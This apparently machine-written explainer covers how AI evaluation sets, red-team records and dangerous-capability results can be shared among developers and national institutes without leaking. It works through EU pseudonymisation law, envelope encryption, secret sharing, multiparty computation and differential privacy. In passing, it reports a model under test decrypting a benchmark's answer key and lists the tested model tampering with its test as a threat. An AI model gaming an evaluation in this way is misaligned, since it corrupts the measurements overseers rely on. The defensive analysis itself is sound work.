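# Protecting confidential AI evaluation data and dangerous-capability results across several parties

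## What is kept confidential, from whom, and why it still has to be shared

AI evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run many tests on their own models. University groups, nonprofits and national bodies run others. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

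People have good reason to guard the information that AI testing uses and produces. A question measures little once a model has seen the answer, and a detailed account of how a model helped with an attack can also serve as instructions for carrying one out. But this information still has to be shared, because the questions usually belong to one organisation and the model to another, and people can't act on a warning they never receive. Cryptographers and hardware engineers have developed several ways to use information jointly without handing it over, each of which protects against only some adversaries.

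### Three kinds of material

An evaluation set consists of a test's questions, tasks, answers and grading rules. If any of it reaches a model during training or while the test is running, the score overstates the model's ability. This is called contamination, and *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares it to a student peeking at the exam. It can happen without theft, for example when a developer's server logs the test prompts and someone later adds the logs to a training run. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. Deliberate cheating is also possible, and *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) calls it "teaching to the test". The paper adds that a private auditor could build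 a business on secret prompts, which would then be the auditor's intellectual property.

Some evaluation sets are hazardous in themselves, because a well-made question can show which step an expert thought worth asking about, even without the answer. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 prompts that 15 specialists with doctorates wrote to test whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones. The highest-risk tier contains 249 of these prompts, on subjects such as obtaining live pathogens and evading the screening of DNA orders. Even biosecurity researchers would need extra vetting to access that tier.

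A dangerous-capability result is a finding about how far a model can help with serious harm, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Someone planning such harm could use it to decide which model to use and for what. Sometimes the finding itself is almost enough to carry out the harm. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The best evidence that a model can find such a weakness is the weakness itself. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

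The law is another reason for secrecy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who study how AI could help develop weapons, or who publish their findings, risk breaking national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Many therefore test models on harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and governments often classify the more direct evidence.

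Withholding results can also do harm. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models could bring people with little training up to expert level on some biology tasks. It argues that hiding this finding would leave policymakers with an outdated picture of the risk, so it reports aggregate results and omits operational detail. Contracts can also keep warnings from people who need them. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies a model, Mythos, that is unusually good at finding software flaws. US congressman Josh Gottheimer objected that a non-disclosure clause kept those companies from passing their findings to others at risk, in a letter included in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Rep. Gottheimer).

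Red-team material consists of the prompts, transcripts and discovered weaknesses that people or systems produce when they attack a model to test it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical record from OpenAI's outside testers, which contains a prompt, the model's reply, a category, a risk rating and notes explaining the rating. If a record contains a jailbreak (a way past the model's safeguards) that few people know, a leak gives it to anyone who wants to misuse the model and shows competitors how the safeguards work.

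A breach can expose workers' personal details as well as clients' secrets. In spring 2026 attackers breached Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported unconfirmed accounts that the attackers had accessed customers' datasets and details of secret projects. Meta suspended its work with the company, and a class action followed on behalf of more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A contractor that supplies red-teamers would hold similar information about its workers and clients.

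Data holders usually protect confidential material by requiring an application and a promise not to share it. To get the unredacted prompts and most harmful replies in *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, applicants must state their purpose, their affiliation and how they will handle the data, and agree not to pass it on. They may get only the smallest subset that their research needs. These rules limit the number of copies but do not stop an approved user from making another.

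### Prompts or weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a full copy and enough hardware can run the model. Developers of proprietary models therefore keep the weights on machines they control and let outsiders send prompts through an interface. An evaluator who uses the interface reveals the test to the developer. If the developer instead hands over the weights, it risks losing a model that was expensive to train and whose safeguards a thief could remove. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues wrote that they knew of no outside evaluator who had received a leading developer's weights in readable form just to keep a benchmark secret.

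In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) make the fullest case that this dilemma undermines outside testing. Their goal is what Beers and Toner call mutual secrecy, where the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions. They define P_M as the set of things the model's owner M wants to hide from the evaluator E, and R_E as the set of things E needs from M to do the job. P_E and R_M are the same with the roles reversed. There is a privacy problem if P_M ∩ R_E is non-empty, and it is mutual if P_E ∩ R_M is also non-empty.

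Examples of the first overlap are easy to find. Developers guard weights, internal activations, training data and a version of the model without safeguards, all of which evaluators can use. The second overlap is less obvious, because a developer has no real need to read the test questions. But it does need assurance that the testers are staying within agreed limits and protecting whatever access they have. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch them work, which also reveals the test to the developer.

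Some developers offer "zero data retention", a commitment not to store prompts. Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether this commitment covered outside evaluations, or whether anyone could check that a developer kept it. Benchmark makers have responded to this doubt by withholding data. The team behind ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, ran OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and did not send the fully private set through the company's interface.

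The argument applies to test methods as well as test questions. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering-wheel position, and changed how the engine behaved. An AI developer would not need such software. It usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout, so it could submit one version of a model for testing and sell another.

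Bucknall and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a sloppy one when tests are secret. They suggest accrediting evaluators and keeping tests secret only as far as their subject requires. The second is that developers know their own models best and could help. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could have deeper access instead, and that independence is worth the effort of rediscovering what the developer already knows. This answer is weaker than the first, because in a test for dangerous capabilities a clumsy evaluator makes the model look safer than it is. "Necessary" is also a strong word, given how much people learn from public benchmarks. It fits best where the questions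 must stay unseen to work or are themselves dangerous.

### What controlled sharing has to guarantee

The wider problem is much older than AI. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term structured transparency for arrangements that enforce rules about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. The paper traces the difficulty to three sources. First, anyone who receives a copy of information controls it from then on. Second, it is hard to share one fact without revealing others. For example, someone who proves their age with a driving licence also shows their address. Third, the traditional remedy is a trusted overseer, who could also misuse what they see.

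They break structured transparency into five parts, and illustrate them with a letter. Each has a counterpart in an AI test:

| Part | In a letter | In a test of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope | The developer's model answers the questions without the developer reading them |
| Output privacy | Leaving sensitive details out of the text | Nobody can work back from the scores to the questions or the weights |
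| Input verification | The signature | The evaluator can check that this is the model on sale |
| Output verification | The wax seal | Both sides can check that the agreed grading code produced the score |
| Flow governance | A safe that only the recipient can open | Nobody can start a run or change the rules without the agreed approvals |

A measure that protects one kind of confidential information may leave another exposed. For example, an evaluator could run a biology test on a perfectly sealed computer, then publish the model's score for each stage of making a pathogen. The questions would stay secret, but the scores would reveal where the model is most useful to an attacker. Privacy also conflicts with verification, because the easiest way to check a claim is to look at the evidence behind it.

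### Encryption, keys and hashes

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, in effect a long secret number, can read it. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and AES is the most widely used cipher of this type. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys, a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and a private key that only its holder can use to decrypt it. This lets two parties who have never met communicate securely. The private key also creates digital signatures, which anyone can check with the public key.

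Encryption at rest protects stored data, so someone who steals the disk can't read it. Encryption in transit protects data as it moves between machines, and web browsers use a protocol called TLS for this. Neither hides an evaluator's prompts from the developer, because TLS only protects them from eavesdroppers along the way and the developer receives them in readable form. Ordinary processors also work on unencrypted data, which is exposed in memory for as long as the computation runs. Encryption in use protects data during that time. One approach uses an enclave, a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Another uses mathematical methods that allow computation on data while it stays encrypted.

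In every case, the protection is only as good as the control of the keys. If an institute encrypts its questions but leaves the key with its cloud company, the questions are protected from outside thieves, but the cloud company can still read them.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to recover the file from its hash. An institute can publish the hash of its questions before a test and the questions themselves years later, and anyone can then confirm that it did not alter them after seeing the scores. Hashing hides content poorly when there are few possibilities for what it could be. If the answer is one of four options, an attacker can hash all four and look for the match.

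Encryption can become easier to break over time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on AES, though only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than real systems use. The findings of December 2026 may matter more, although the two companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which they urged everyone to adopt. The US National Security Agency warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read once they can, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The risk is greater for material that stays sensitive longer. Instructions for making a virus more transmissible will still be dangerous in thirty years, while a coding benchmark may be worthless in three because every model has solved it.

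### The adversaries

A threat model states which adversaries a measure resists, what they can do and who is trusted. (Red-teamers use the phrase more loosely, for deciding which risks in an AI system to examine first.) The standard vocabulary comes from research on joint computation between parties who distrust each other. Aumann and Lindell (2009), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, distinguish semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol, from malicious ones, who may depart from it in any way. No coalition of corrupted parties, on their definition, should learn more than the protocol allows or make the result wrong. For test material the list of adversaries is longer:

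- **A curious partner** is the semi-honest adversary. It does everything it agreed to do, and studies whatever passes through its hands.
- **A cheating partner**, or active adversary, breaks the rules. It might swap in a different model or feed in false data.
- **Colluding partners** pool what they hold to learn what none could learn alone.
- **An insider** works for one of the parties and has legitimate access, so encryption that locks out strangers does not lock out this person.
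- **The cloud host** owns the machines on which the test runs.
- **A state that can compel disclosure** may order a company to surrender data or keys, and may forbid it to tell its partners.
- **An outside attacker** has no role in the arrangement and breaks in, often through a supplier, as at Mercor.
- **The tested model itself** may look for the answers or tamper with the test if it has tools and a network connection.

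One organisation can hold several of these roles at once. In the trial that Isaac and colleagues describe, Google owned both the model being tested and the cloud the test ran on, so a promise that the host and the developer would not collude would have given little assurance.

### Three developers and two institutes

In a hypothetical example, two national institutes, North and South, have each tested models from three developers, A, B and C, for biological and cyber risks. Each institute holds its own questions, scores and transcripts, and each developer holds its own model weights and red-team records. Real institutes are moving towards this position. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to share research findings.

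North wants to test A's next model on its biology questions before release. A will not let the weights leave its building, and North will not send the questions to A's interface. North also wants proof that the model it tests is the one A will sell.

The institutes want to use their combined evidence to find out how many of the three models have crossed an agreed danger threshold. North's government has classified its transcripts, so South cannot simply ask for them. The developers would accept a published total, but none wants its rivals to see its score.

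Finally, B has found a prompt that disables its model's safeguards and may well work on A's and C's models. A warning would have to be precise to be useful to A and C, but a precise warning would show both competitors how B's safeguards work and give every employee who read it a working attack on B's model.

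## Pseudonymisation and encryption: the legal and formal tests

North, one of the two hypothetical institutes, could remove the models' names from its results before sending them to South, or it could encrypt the whole file. Both methods are familiar and take little effort. How well they protect the results depends on what other people already know and on who has the key. European privacy regulators have had to answer both questions in detail because companies constantly send personal records to other countries.

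In July 2020, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Schrems II that personal data leaving the EU must keep a level of protection "essentially equivalent" to the one it has there. Many companies relied on contracts for this, but a contract does not bind a foreign government that never signed it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's privacy regulators agree on common guidance, therefore worked out which technical measures could provide the missing protection. Its *Recommendations 01/2020 on measures that supplement transfer tools* (final version, June 2021) are the most explicit official statement of the assumptions that encryption and pseudonymisation rely on.

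The EDPB's tests cover only personal data. In AI testing, that means information about red-teamers, annotators (people who label or grade a model's output) and users whose conversations end up in transcripts. A virology question or a model's score is usually not personal data, so applying the tests to it is an analogy. The analogy works well for encryption, which protects any file in the same way, but less well for pseudonymisation, because removing the author's name from a question about growing a dangerous virus does not make the question less dangerous.

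### What the regulators assume

The adversary in the recommendations is the government of a country that the data reaches or passes through. It may copy the data in transit, tamper with it, or order the recipient to hand it over. The EDPB points out that American companies subject to section 702 of FISA, a US surveillance law, may have to surrender their encryption keys too.

Backup storage is the simplest case. A European organisation stores data with a foreign hosting company that never needs to read it. The EDPB accepts encryption as effective here if the organisation meets all of these conditions:

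1. It encrypts the data before sending it and verifies who the recipient is.
2. It uses an up-to-date cipher that the foreign authorities could not break with the resources they have.
3. It chooses a cipher and key length that will hold for as long as the data must stay secret.
4. It uses well-maintained software with no known vulnerabilities, and has verified that the software implements the cipher correctly.
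5. It manages its keys reliably, from creating them to revoking them.
6. It alone controls the keys, or a party it trusts does so in the European Economic Area or somewhere with equivalent protection.

Guessing the key is rarely a practical way to break encryption. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about five trillion years, on average, to find the right one. Cryptographers require more than resistance to guessing, and they define a cipher's security through a game. An attacker chooses two messages of equal length, a defender encrypts one at random, and the attacker guesses which. The cipher is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power does noticeably better than chance, so that |Pr(correct guess) − ½| is negligible. The messages must be the same length because encryption does not hide size, so an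 encrypted evaluation set can reveal roughly how many questions it contains. The game also assumes that the attacker doesn't have the key. A mathematical proof can't rule out mistakes by the people who manage the keys, which is why the EDPB's list goes on to cover software and key management.

The conditions for sending pseudonymised data abroad, for example for research, are harder to meet. It must be impossible to attribute a record to a person, or pick that person out of a larger group, without additional information such as the table that matches codes to names. Only the sender, or a party it trusts in a suitable jurisdiction, may hold that information. The sender must also analyse the data thoroughly and establish that the foreign authorities could not identify anyone by cross-referencing it with what they probably already have. This means estimating what an intelligence service knows,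 which few organisations can do with any confidence. The EDPB warns particularly about records of how people used an online service. These records, much like red-team logs, contain the time of access, the order in which someone used the features and the type of device, all of which can help to identify a user.

The EDPB also recommends using a lookup table rather than relying on cryptography alone to make the codes. If North encrypts the model names, anyone who later breaks the cipher or obtains the key can recover all of them. Drawing a random code for each model and recording it in a table leaves no cipher to break.

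The EDPB could not think of any effective technical measure for one common arrangement, in which a cloud provider abroad needs readable data to do its job and the authorities there can in practice demand more than is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Encrypting the data in transit and on the provider's disks does not solve the problem if the provider has the keys. The EDPB took the same view of giving a foreign partner remote access to readable data, so letting South's staff log in to North's database would be no safer than sending them a copy. It did accept splitting data between processors in different countries, under strict conditions, and left open whether future technology would let a provider work on data without seeing it.

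An ordinary test of a proprietary model resembles the cloud case, because the developer or its cloud company receives the questions in readable form. The legal finding is narrower than the technical one because the EDPB was worried about excessive state access. An evaluator also has to worry about the developer, whatever the local law.

The analogy also fits less well when the recipient is a government body. The recommendations treat the recipient as separate from the state that might seek the data, and even provide for recipients, such as doctors and lawyers, whom local law may protect from the state's demands. A national AI institute is part of a state, so if South sends North a readable transcript, North's government has it.

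### Identifiable to whom?

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has since changed how lawyers think about coded data with its judgment of 4 September 2025 in EDPS v SRB (*Case C-413/23 P*). The case concerns the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks. The SRB had collected comments from shareholders and creditors affected by one of its decisions. It replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to them, according to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*. The law firm A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* explains that the SRB then shared the coded data with its contractor Deloitte, which it had not named as a recipient. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had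 failed in its duty to inform people. A lower court annulled that finding in 2023, but the CJEU set the lower court's judgment aside.

Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* reports that, under the ruling, whether coded data is personal depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. The same file can therefore be personal data for the organisation that made the codes and anonymous for the one that receives it. The SRB still had a duty to inform, however. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) reports that the court judged this duty from the SRB's viewpoint at the time of collection, when it knew who everyone was. The court also held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions.

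Eight months earlier, the EDPB had proposed a stricter test in its draft *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025). Under the draft, coded data remains personal even when different parties hold the codes and the key, if the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) or another person is reasonably likely to be able to combine them. On a natural reading, Deloitte would hold personal data simply because the SRB still had the table, whereas the court looked at what Deloitte itself could do.

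The EDPB gathered views on the ruling from 115 participants in December 2025. Its *Report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation of 12 December 2025* (2026) refers to the pseudonymisation guidelines as ongoing work, and the EDPB does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. It has meanwhile adopted the court's approach in a separate draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which was open for comment until 30 October 2026.

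The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding to the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, a test based on each organisation's own ability to identify people, according to Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation*. The Council, which represents the member states, preferred to keep the existing definition of personal data. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council's position of 21 October 2026 would add an article on when pseudonymised data is personal.

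Suppose developer B wants to send coded red-team transcripts to two recipients, a contractor that will sort them on B's instructions and an institute that will decide for itself what to study. Under the EDPB's 2026 draft, whether the transcripts are personal data for the contractor depends on whether B can identify the red-teamers. B can, so they are personal data for the contractor too, even if it has never seen a name. For the institute, the answer depends on its own means of identifying the red-teamers. But if the institute is likely to pass the transcripts on, and the next recipient may be able to identify the red-teamers, the transcripts become personal data for the institute as well. B probably also has to tell its red-teamers at the outset that the institute will receive their work, because the notes in which they justify a risk rating are opinions, much like the comments the SRB collected.

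A promise not to identify anyone carries limited weight. The EDPB assumes that people generally obey the law unless there is evidence to the contrary, but it does not treat a contract as equivalent to a legal prohibition, because the parties can revise or ignore it. Its list of people who might try to identify someone includes rogue employees, foreign intelligence agencies and cybercriminals. It cautions against ruling anyone out for lack of motive, since motives change and people also identify others by accident. Some participants at the December event had wanted regulators to leave illegal attacks out of the assessment, and others replied that nobody could disregard hackers. For AI testing, the second group has the better case. If a breach like the one at Mercor exposed the names and work histories of a contractor's red-teamers, an institute might be able to put names to transcripts that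 had previously been anonymous to it.

### Finding one model in a coded table

The usual way to defeat pseudonymisation is linkage, which means matching a coded record with another source that contains the person's name. A combination of details can identify someone even if no single detail is unique. The EDPB gives the example of a street where many people are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both.

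The same thing can happen to models. Suppose North has tested eight models and sends South the table below. Context length is the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (word fragments). The last column, group size, is the number of rows with the same test month and context length.

| Code | Test month | Context length | Biology score | Group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | March | 200,000 | 41% | 2 |
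| K2 | March | 200,000 | 38% | 2 |
| K3 | March | 1,000,000 | 52% | 2 |
| K4 | March | 1,000,000 | 47% | 2 |
| K5 | June | 200,000 | 44% | 3 |
| K6 | June | 200,000 | 58% | 3 |
| K7 | June | 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| K8 | June | 200,000 | 49% | 3 |

Four of the models were tested in June, and three have a context length of a million tokens. Only K7 fits both descriptions, so its group has one row. A table is k-anonymous if every group contains at least k rows, and here k = 1. Developers normally announce their models' release dates and context lengths. If C was the only developer to release a million-token model that summer, anyone who gets the table can work out that C's model scored 63%.

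North could make the groups larger by replacing the months with "first half of the year". That leaves a group of five models with the shorter context length and a group of three with the longer one. Someone who knows only that C's model takes a million tokens now has a one-in-three chance of picking the right row. But if the institutes' danger threshold is 45%, all three models in that group are above it, so that person can tell that C's model crossed the threshold without knowing which row is C's. For the EDPB, anonymous data has to pass a separate test for this kind of inference, as well as tests for unique records and for linkage.

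The developers also know more than an outsider. If the three rows belong to A, B and C, A recognises its own score and knows that C's is one of the other two. If A and B collude, they can identify C's score from the remaining row. North could also drop context length, which would put all eight models in one group, but South might have wanted the table to compare models by context length.

Totals can reveal individual results too. In an example from the EDPB, a company pays its six engineers a total of €550,000 a year and the five on one team a total of €480,000, so the sixth must earn €70,000. If North and South announced that one of two models had crossed the threshold, and a month later that two of three had, everyone would know that the added model had crossed it. Anyone planning a series of publications therefore has to check each one against all the earlier ones. The EDPB expects AI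 agents to make such deductions cheaper, particularly where the sources are public, as release notes are.

### One data key for several parties

Encryption avoids the problem of guessing what outsiders already know. With more than one recipient, though, North has to decide how each of them will open the file. It could give everyone the same password, but then it could not withdraw the password from one party without changing it for all. The standard solution is envelope encryption. If North wants to share an archive of transcripts, *m*, with South and with developer A, it works like this:

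1. North generates a random data key, *K*, and encrypts the archive once with a fast symmetric cipher: *c* = Enc(*K*, *m*).
2. North encrypts *K* separately with each party's public key, including its own. South's copy is *w*(South) = Enc(*pk*(South), *K*), and A's copy is *w*(A) = Enc(*pk*(A), *K*).
3. North stores the encrypted archive and these wrapped keys together, if it likes on an ordinary cloud server.
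4. South uses its private key to recover *K* from *w*(South), then uses *K* to decrypt *c*. A does the same with its own copy.

The archive may take up many gigabytes, but a wrapped key is tiny, so adding another institute later takes almost no extra work. Each recipient can open the archive without asking the others. North must also verify that the public key it uses for South belongs to South, because an attacker who substituted their own key would receive a working copy of *K*. In its 2021 recommendations, the EDPB requires such a check when the sender relies on a recipient whom local law protects.

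Each party should keep its own private key on equipment that it controls. Many organisations use a hardware security module, a device that performs operations with a key without releasing it. The cloud company should have no key, otherwise the arrangement becomes the one for which the EDPB found no remedy. The developer of the model under test should not have a key to the evaluation set. Inside an institute, the people who analyse coded results should not have access to the table that matches codes to models. The EDPB's 2025 draft also requires this separation for personal data. An institute can guard against a dishonest employee by requiring two officers to approve each use of a key. It also needs a backup of the key in separate custody, because nobody can decrypt the archive if every copy is lost.

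To revoke South's access, North can delete *w*(South) from the server, so that South can no longer fetch the data key *K* from there. But South may have already saved *K*, or the archive itself, and North cannot delete those copies. North can still encrypt all new material with a fresh key, *K*′, and wrap *K*′ only for the remaining parties. Using many keys from the start limits how much material a dropped partner can get. If an institute divides 500 questions into ten equal batches, each with its own key, and releases the keys one at a time, a partner dropped after the fourth batch has had access to only 200 questions.

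Once a recipient decrypts a file, encryption no longer limits what they can do with it, and the sender has to rely on the contract alone. Access logs may show who requested a key, but not what that person did with the text afterwards. Keeping the key close to the encrypted file is riskier still. BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, did this with its answers, and a model under test decrypted them.

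### Copying now and decrypting later

In a footnote to its 2021 recommendations, the EDPB considers authorities that store encrypted data until they can read it. It counts encryption as effective against them only if decrypting the data later would no longer infringe people's rights, for instance because the data could no longer identify anyone.

The footnote expresses particular concern about the public-key algorithms in common use in 2021. In envelope encryption, these algorithms protect the wrapped keys, and an attacker who has copied the whole package needs to break only one wrapped key to get *K* and decrypt the archive. If North and South have switched to algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers and A has not, A's wrapped key is the weak point for all three. North cannot fix this later by re-encrypting the archive, because that does not change the attacker's copy.

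For an evaluation set, the EDPB's condition means the encryption must stay secure for longer than the questions need to stay secret. North can only guess how long a cipher will stay secure, and the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 are a reason to guess cautiously.

No cipher that depends on limits to an attacker's computing power can meet that condition with certainty for biological material that stays dangerous indefinitely. The footnote makes an exception for methods that are provably secure against unlimited computing power, such as standard secret sharing.

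## Splitting data among custodians and computing on the pieces

North could protect its biology questions from a dishonest custodian by making sure that no custodian has all of them. Just cutting up the file would still leave each part readable. If one custodian stores questions 1 to 250 and another stores the rest, a thief who robs either of them gets 250 usable questions. Cutting up an encryption key also protects it poorly, because someone with half of a 128-bit key has only 2⁶⁴ possibilities left to try. A machine that would need five trillion years to guess the whole key would find the missing half in about nine seconds.

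Secret sharing avoids this problem. It splits a secret into pieces, called shares, so that a set number of them can recover the secret but any smaller number give no information about it. Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented it independently in 1979, and Shamir's version uses little more than school algebra.

### A secret on a line

Two points determine a straight line, but one point does not. Suppose North's secret is the number 42, and it wants any two of three custodians to be able to recover it. North picks a random slope, here 17, and draws the line

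f(x) = 42 + 17x (modulo 101)

"Modulo 101" means keeping the remainder after dividing by 101. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. Custodian 1 gets f(1) = 59, custodian 2 gets f(2) = 76 and custodian 3 gets f(3) = 93. A fourth custodian would get 9, the remainder when 110 is divided by 101.

Custodians 1 and 2 can see that the line rises by 17 between their points, so one step back from 59 takes them to 42. Each pair has its own formula for the same result:

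- Custodians 1 and 2: 2 × 59 − 76 = 42
- Custodians 1 and 3: (3 × 59 − 93) ÷ 2 = 42
- Custodians 2 and 3: 3 × 76 − 2 × 93 = 42

Custodian 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 59 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 59. If it were 100, the slope would be 60, because 160 is 59 modulo 101. Every possible secret from 0 to 100 has exactly one slope that fits, and North was equally likely to pick any of them. So for every possible secret *s*,

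Pr(secret = *s* | share = 59) = Pr(secret = *s*)

Custodian 1 knows no more about the secret than it did before receiving the share. This requires the modulus, because in ordinary arithmetic with a positive slope, a share of 59 would show that the secret was below 59.

A faster computer would not help custodian 1 either. Trying all 101 slopes gives a list of all 101 possible secrets, with nothing to mark the right one. With an ordinary cipher, by contrast, someone with enough computing power will eventually find the one key that makes the text readable. Cryptographers call the stronger protection information-theoretic security, and it is the exception in the EDPB's footnote about authorities that store data to decrypt later. No advance in code-breaking can weaken it, but North must choose a new random slope each time. If North used 17 again for a second secret, 50, custodian 1 would receive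 67 and could tell from the two shares that the secrets differ by 8.

To share a file, North converts it into a series of numbers and shares each one with a fresh slope. Each custodian's share is then as big as the file. People usually encrypt a large archive and share only the key, which saves space but makes the archive's secrecy depend on the cipher again. An evaluation set of 500 written questions is small enough to share directly, which is the better choice if the questions will still be dangerous in thirty years. North should also deliver the shares by courier, because an attacker who recorded two of them being sent over ordinary encrypted connections could decrypt them decades later and combine them.

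### Theft, loss and vetoes

For a threshold of *t* custodians, North replaces the line with a random curve of degree *t* − 1, which takes *t* points to determine. A higher threshold makes the secret harder to steal but easier to lose by accident, and it gives more power to a custodian who refuses to cooperate.

| Shares needed | Shares a thief must steal | Lost shares the group can survive | Refusals that block access |
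|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

A government might want a veto over its own institute's material. Requiring all three shares would provide one, but it would also give the other two custodians a veto, and a fire at any site would destroy the secret. North could instead add a random number to the secret, keep that number, and share the sum among the others under a 2-of-3 rule. The others could not then recover the secret without North, but North would have to look after its number very carefully.

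The number of custodians is misleading if one organisation can obtain the shares of several. A cloud company that rents out three of the servers could access the shares on all three, and a court can order two institutes in the same country to hand over theirs.

A thief might also steal one share this year and another next year. To prevent this, the custodians can refresh their shares by adding points from a random line that passes through zero. Adding 5x, for example, changes the shares to 64, 86 and 7 but leaves the secret at 42. A thief who combined the old 59 with the new 86 would get 32. This works only if the custodians delete their old shares.

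### Adding three scores

Anyone who combines the shares to use the secret also learns it. With multiparty computation (MPC), the parties compute on the shares without combining them and reveal only the result.

Suppose developers A, B and C have each run the same 33 dangerous tasks on their own models, which solved 12, 30 and 7 of them. They are willing to publish the total but not their own counts. They can use additive shares, random numbers that add up to the count and that are all necessary to recover it:

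1. Each developer draws two random numbers from 0 to 100 and chooses a third so that all three add up to its count modulo 101. A draws 45 and 80, so its third number is 89, because 45 + 80 + 89 = 214, which is 12 modulo 101.
2. Each developer keeps one of its numbers and sends one to each of the others over a private channel.
3. Each developer adds up the three numbers it now has and announces the subtotal.
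4. Anyone can add the subtotals to get the total.

| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's shares | 45 | 80 | 89 | 12 |
| B's shares | 71 | 22 | 38 | 30 |
| C's shares | 16 | 64 | 28 | 7 |
| Subtotal, modulo 101 | 31 | 65 | 54 | 49 |

The subtotals add up to 150, which is 49 modulo 101. The modulus has to be larger than the highest possible total, which is 99 here. A has seen two random numbers, 71 from B and 16 from C. With these and the subtotals, A can work out only that B and C solved 37 tasks between them.

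Each custodian can do addition alone, but multiplication takes more work. If each custodian multiplies its points on two lines, the results lie on a parabola, which takes three points to determine rather than two. The custodians then have to exchange more messages to get back to a line. Comparing a secret score with a threshold takes a series of multiplications. This is practical for a handful of scores, but running a large language model this way would take billions of multiplications for every word.

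### What the total gives away

If A and B collude, they can subtract their own counts from the total to get C's (49 − 12 − 30 = 7). A better protocol would not prevent this, because the same subtraction would work if a trusted judge had collected the counts and read out the total. Aumann and Lindell's standard is that a coalition should learn no more than the protocol allows. That does not protect C, because the protocol allows everyone to learn the total. As Stalla-Bourdillon and Rossi explain in *The technical fix for international data transfers*, the parties can learn anything that follows from the result and their own inputs.

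Sometimes a party can work out the others' inputs without colluding with anyone. Suppose North and South want to know how many of the three models have crossed the danger threshold. If the threshold is ten tasks, each developer could enter 1 if its model has crossed it and 0 if not. The total would be 2, and C, having entered 0, would know that both rivals' models had crossed.

One defence is a minimum group size. If the developers agreed never to publish a total with fewer than ten contributors, two colluders could work out only the combined count of the other eight. But there may not be ten developers with models worth including, and anyone could still subtract one published total from the next to find a newcomer's count.

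Differential privacy deals with subtraction by adding random noise to the result. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of inputs that differ only in one developer's count. A publication method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*)

A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, the published figure can change the odds between any two guesses about C's count by a factor of at most 2.7, even if A and B pool everything they know. The parties have to generate the noise jointly inside the protocol, because if A drew it alone, A could subtract it. The privacy loss adds up across publications, so twelve monthly publications at ε = 1 have a total ε of 12, which gives very little protection.

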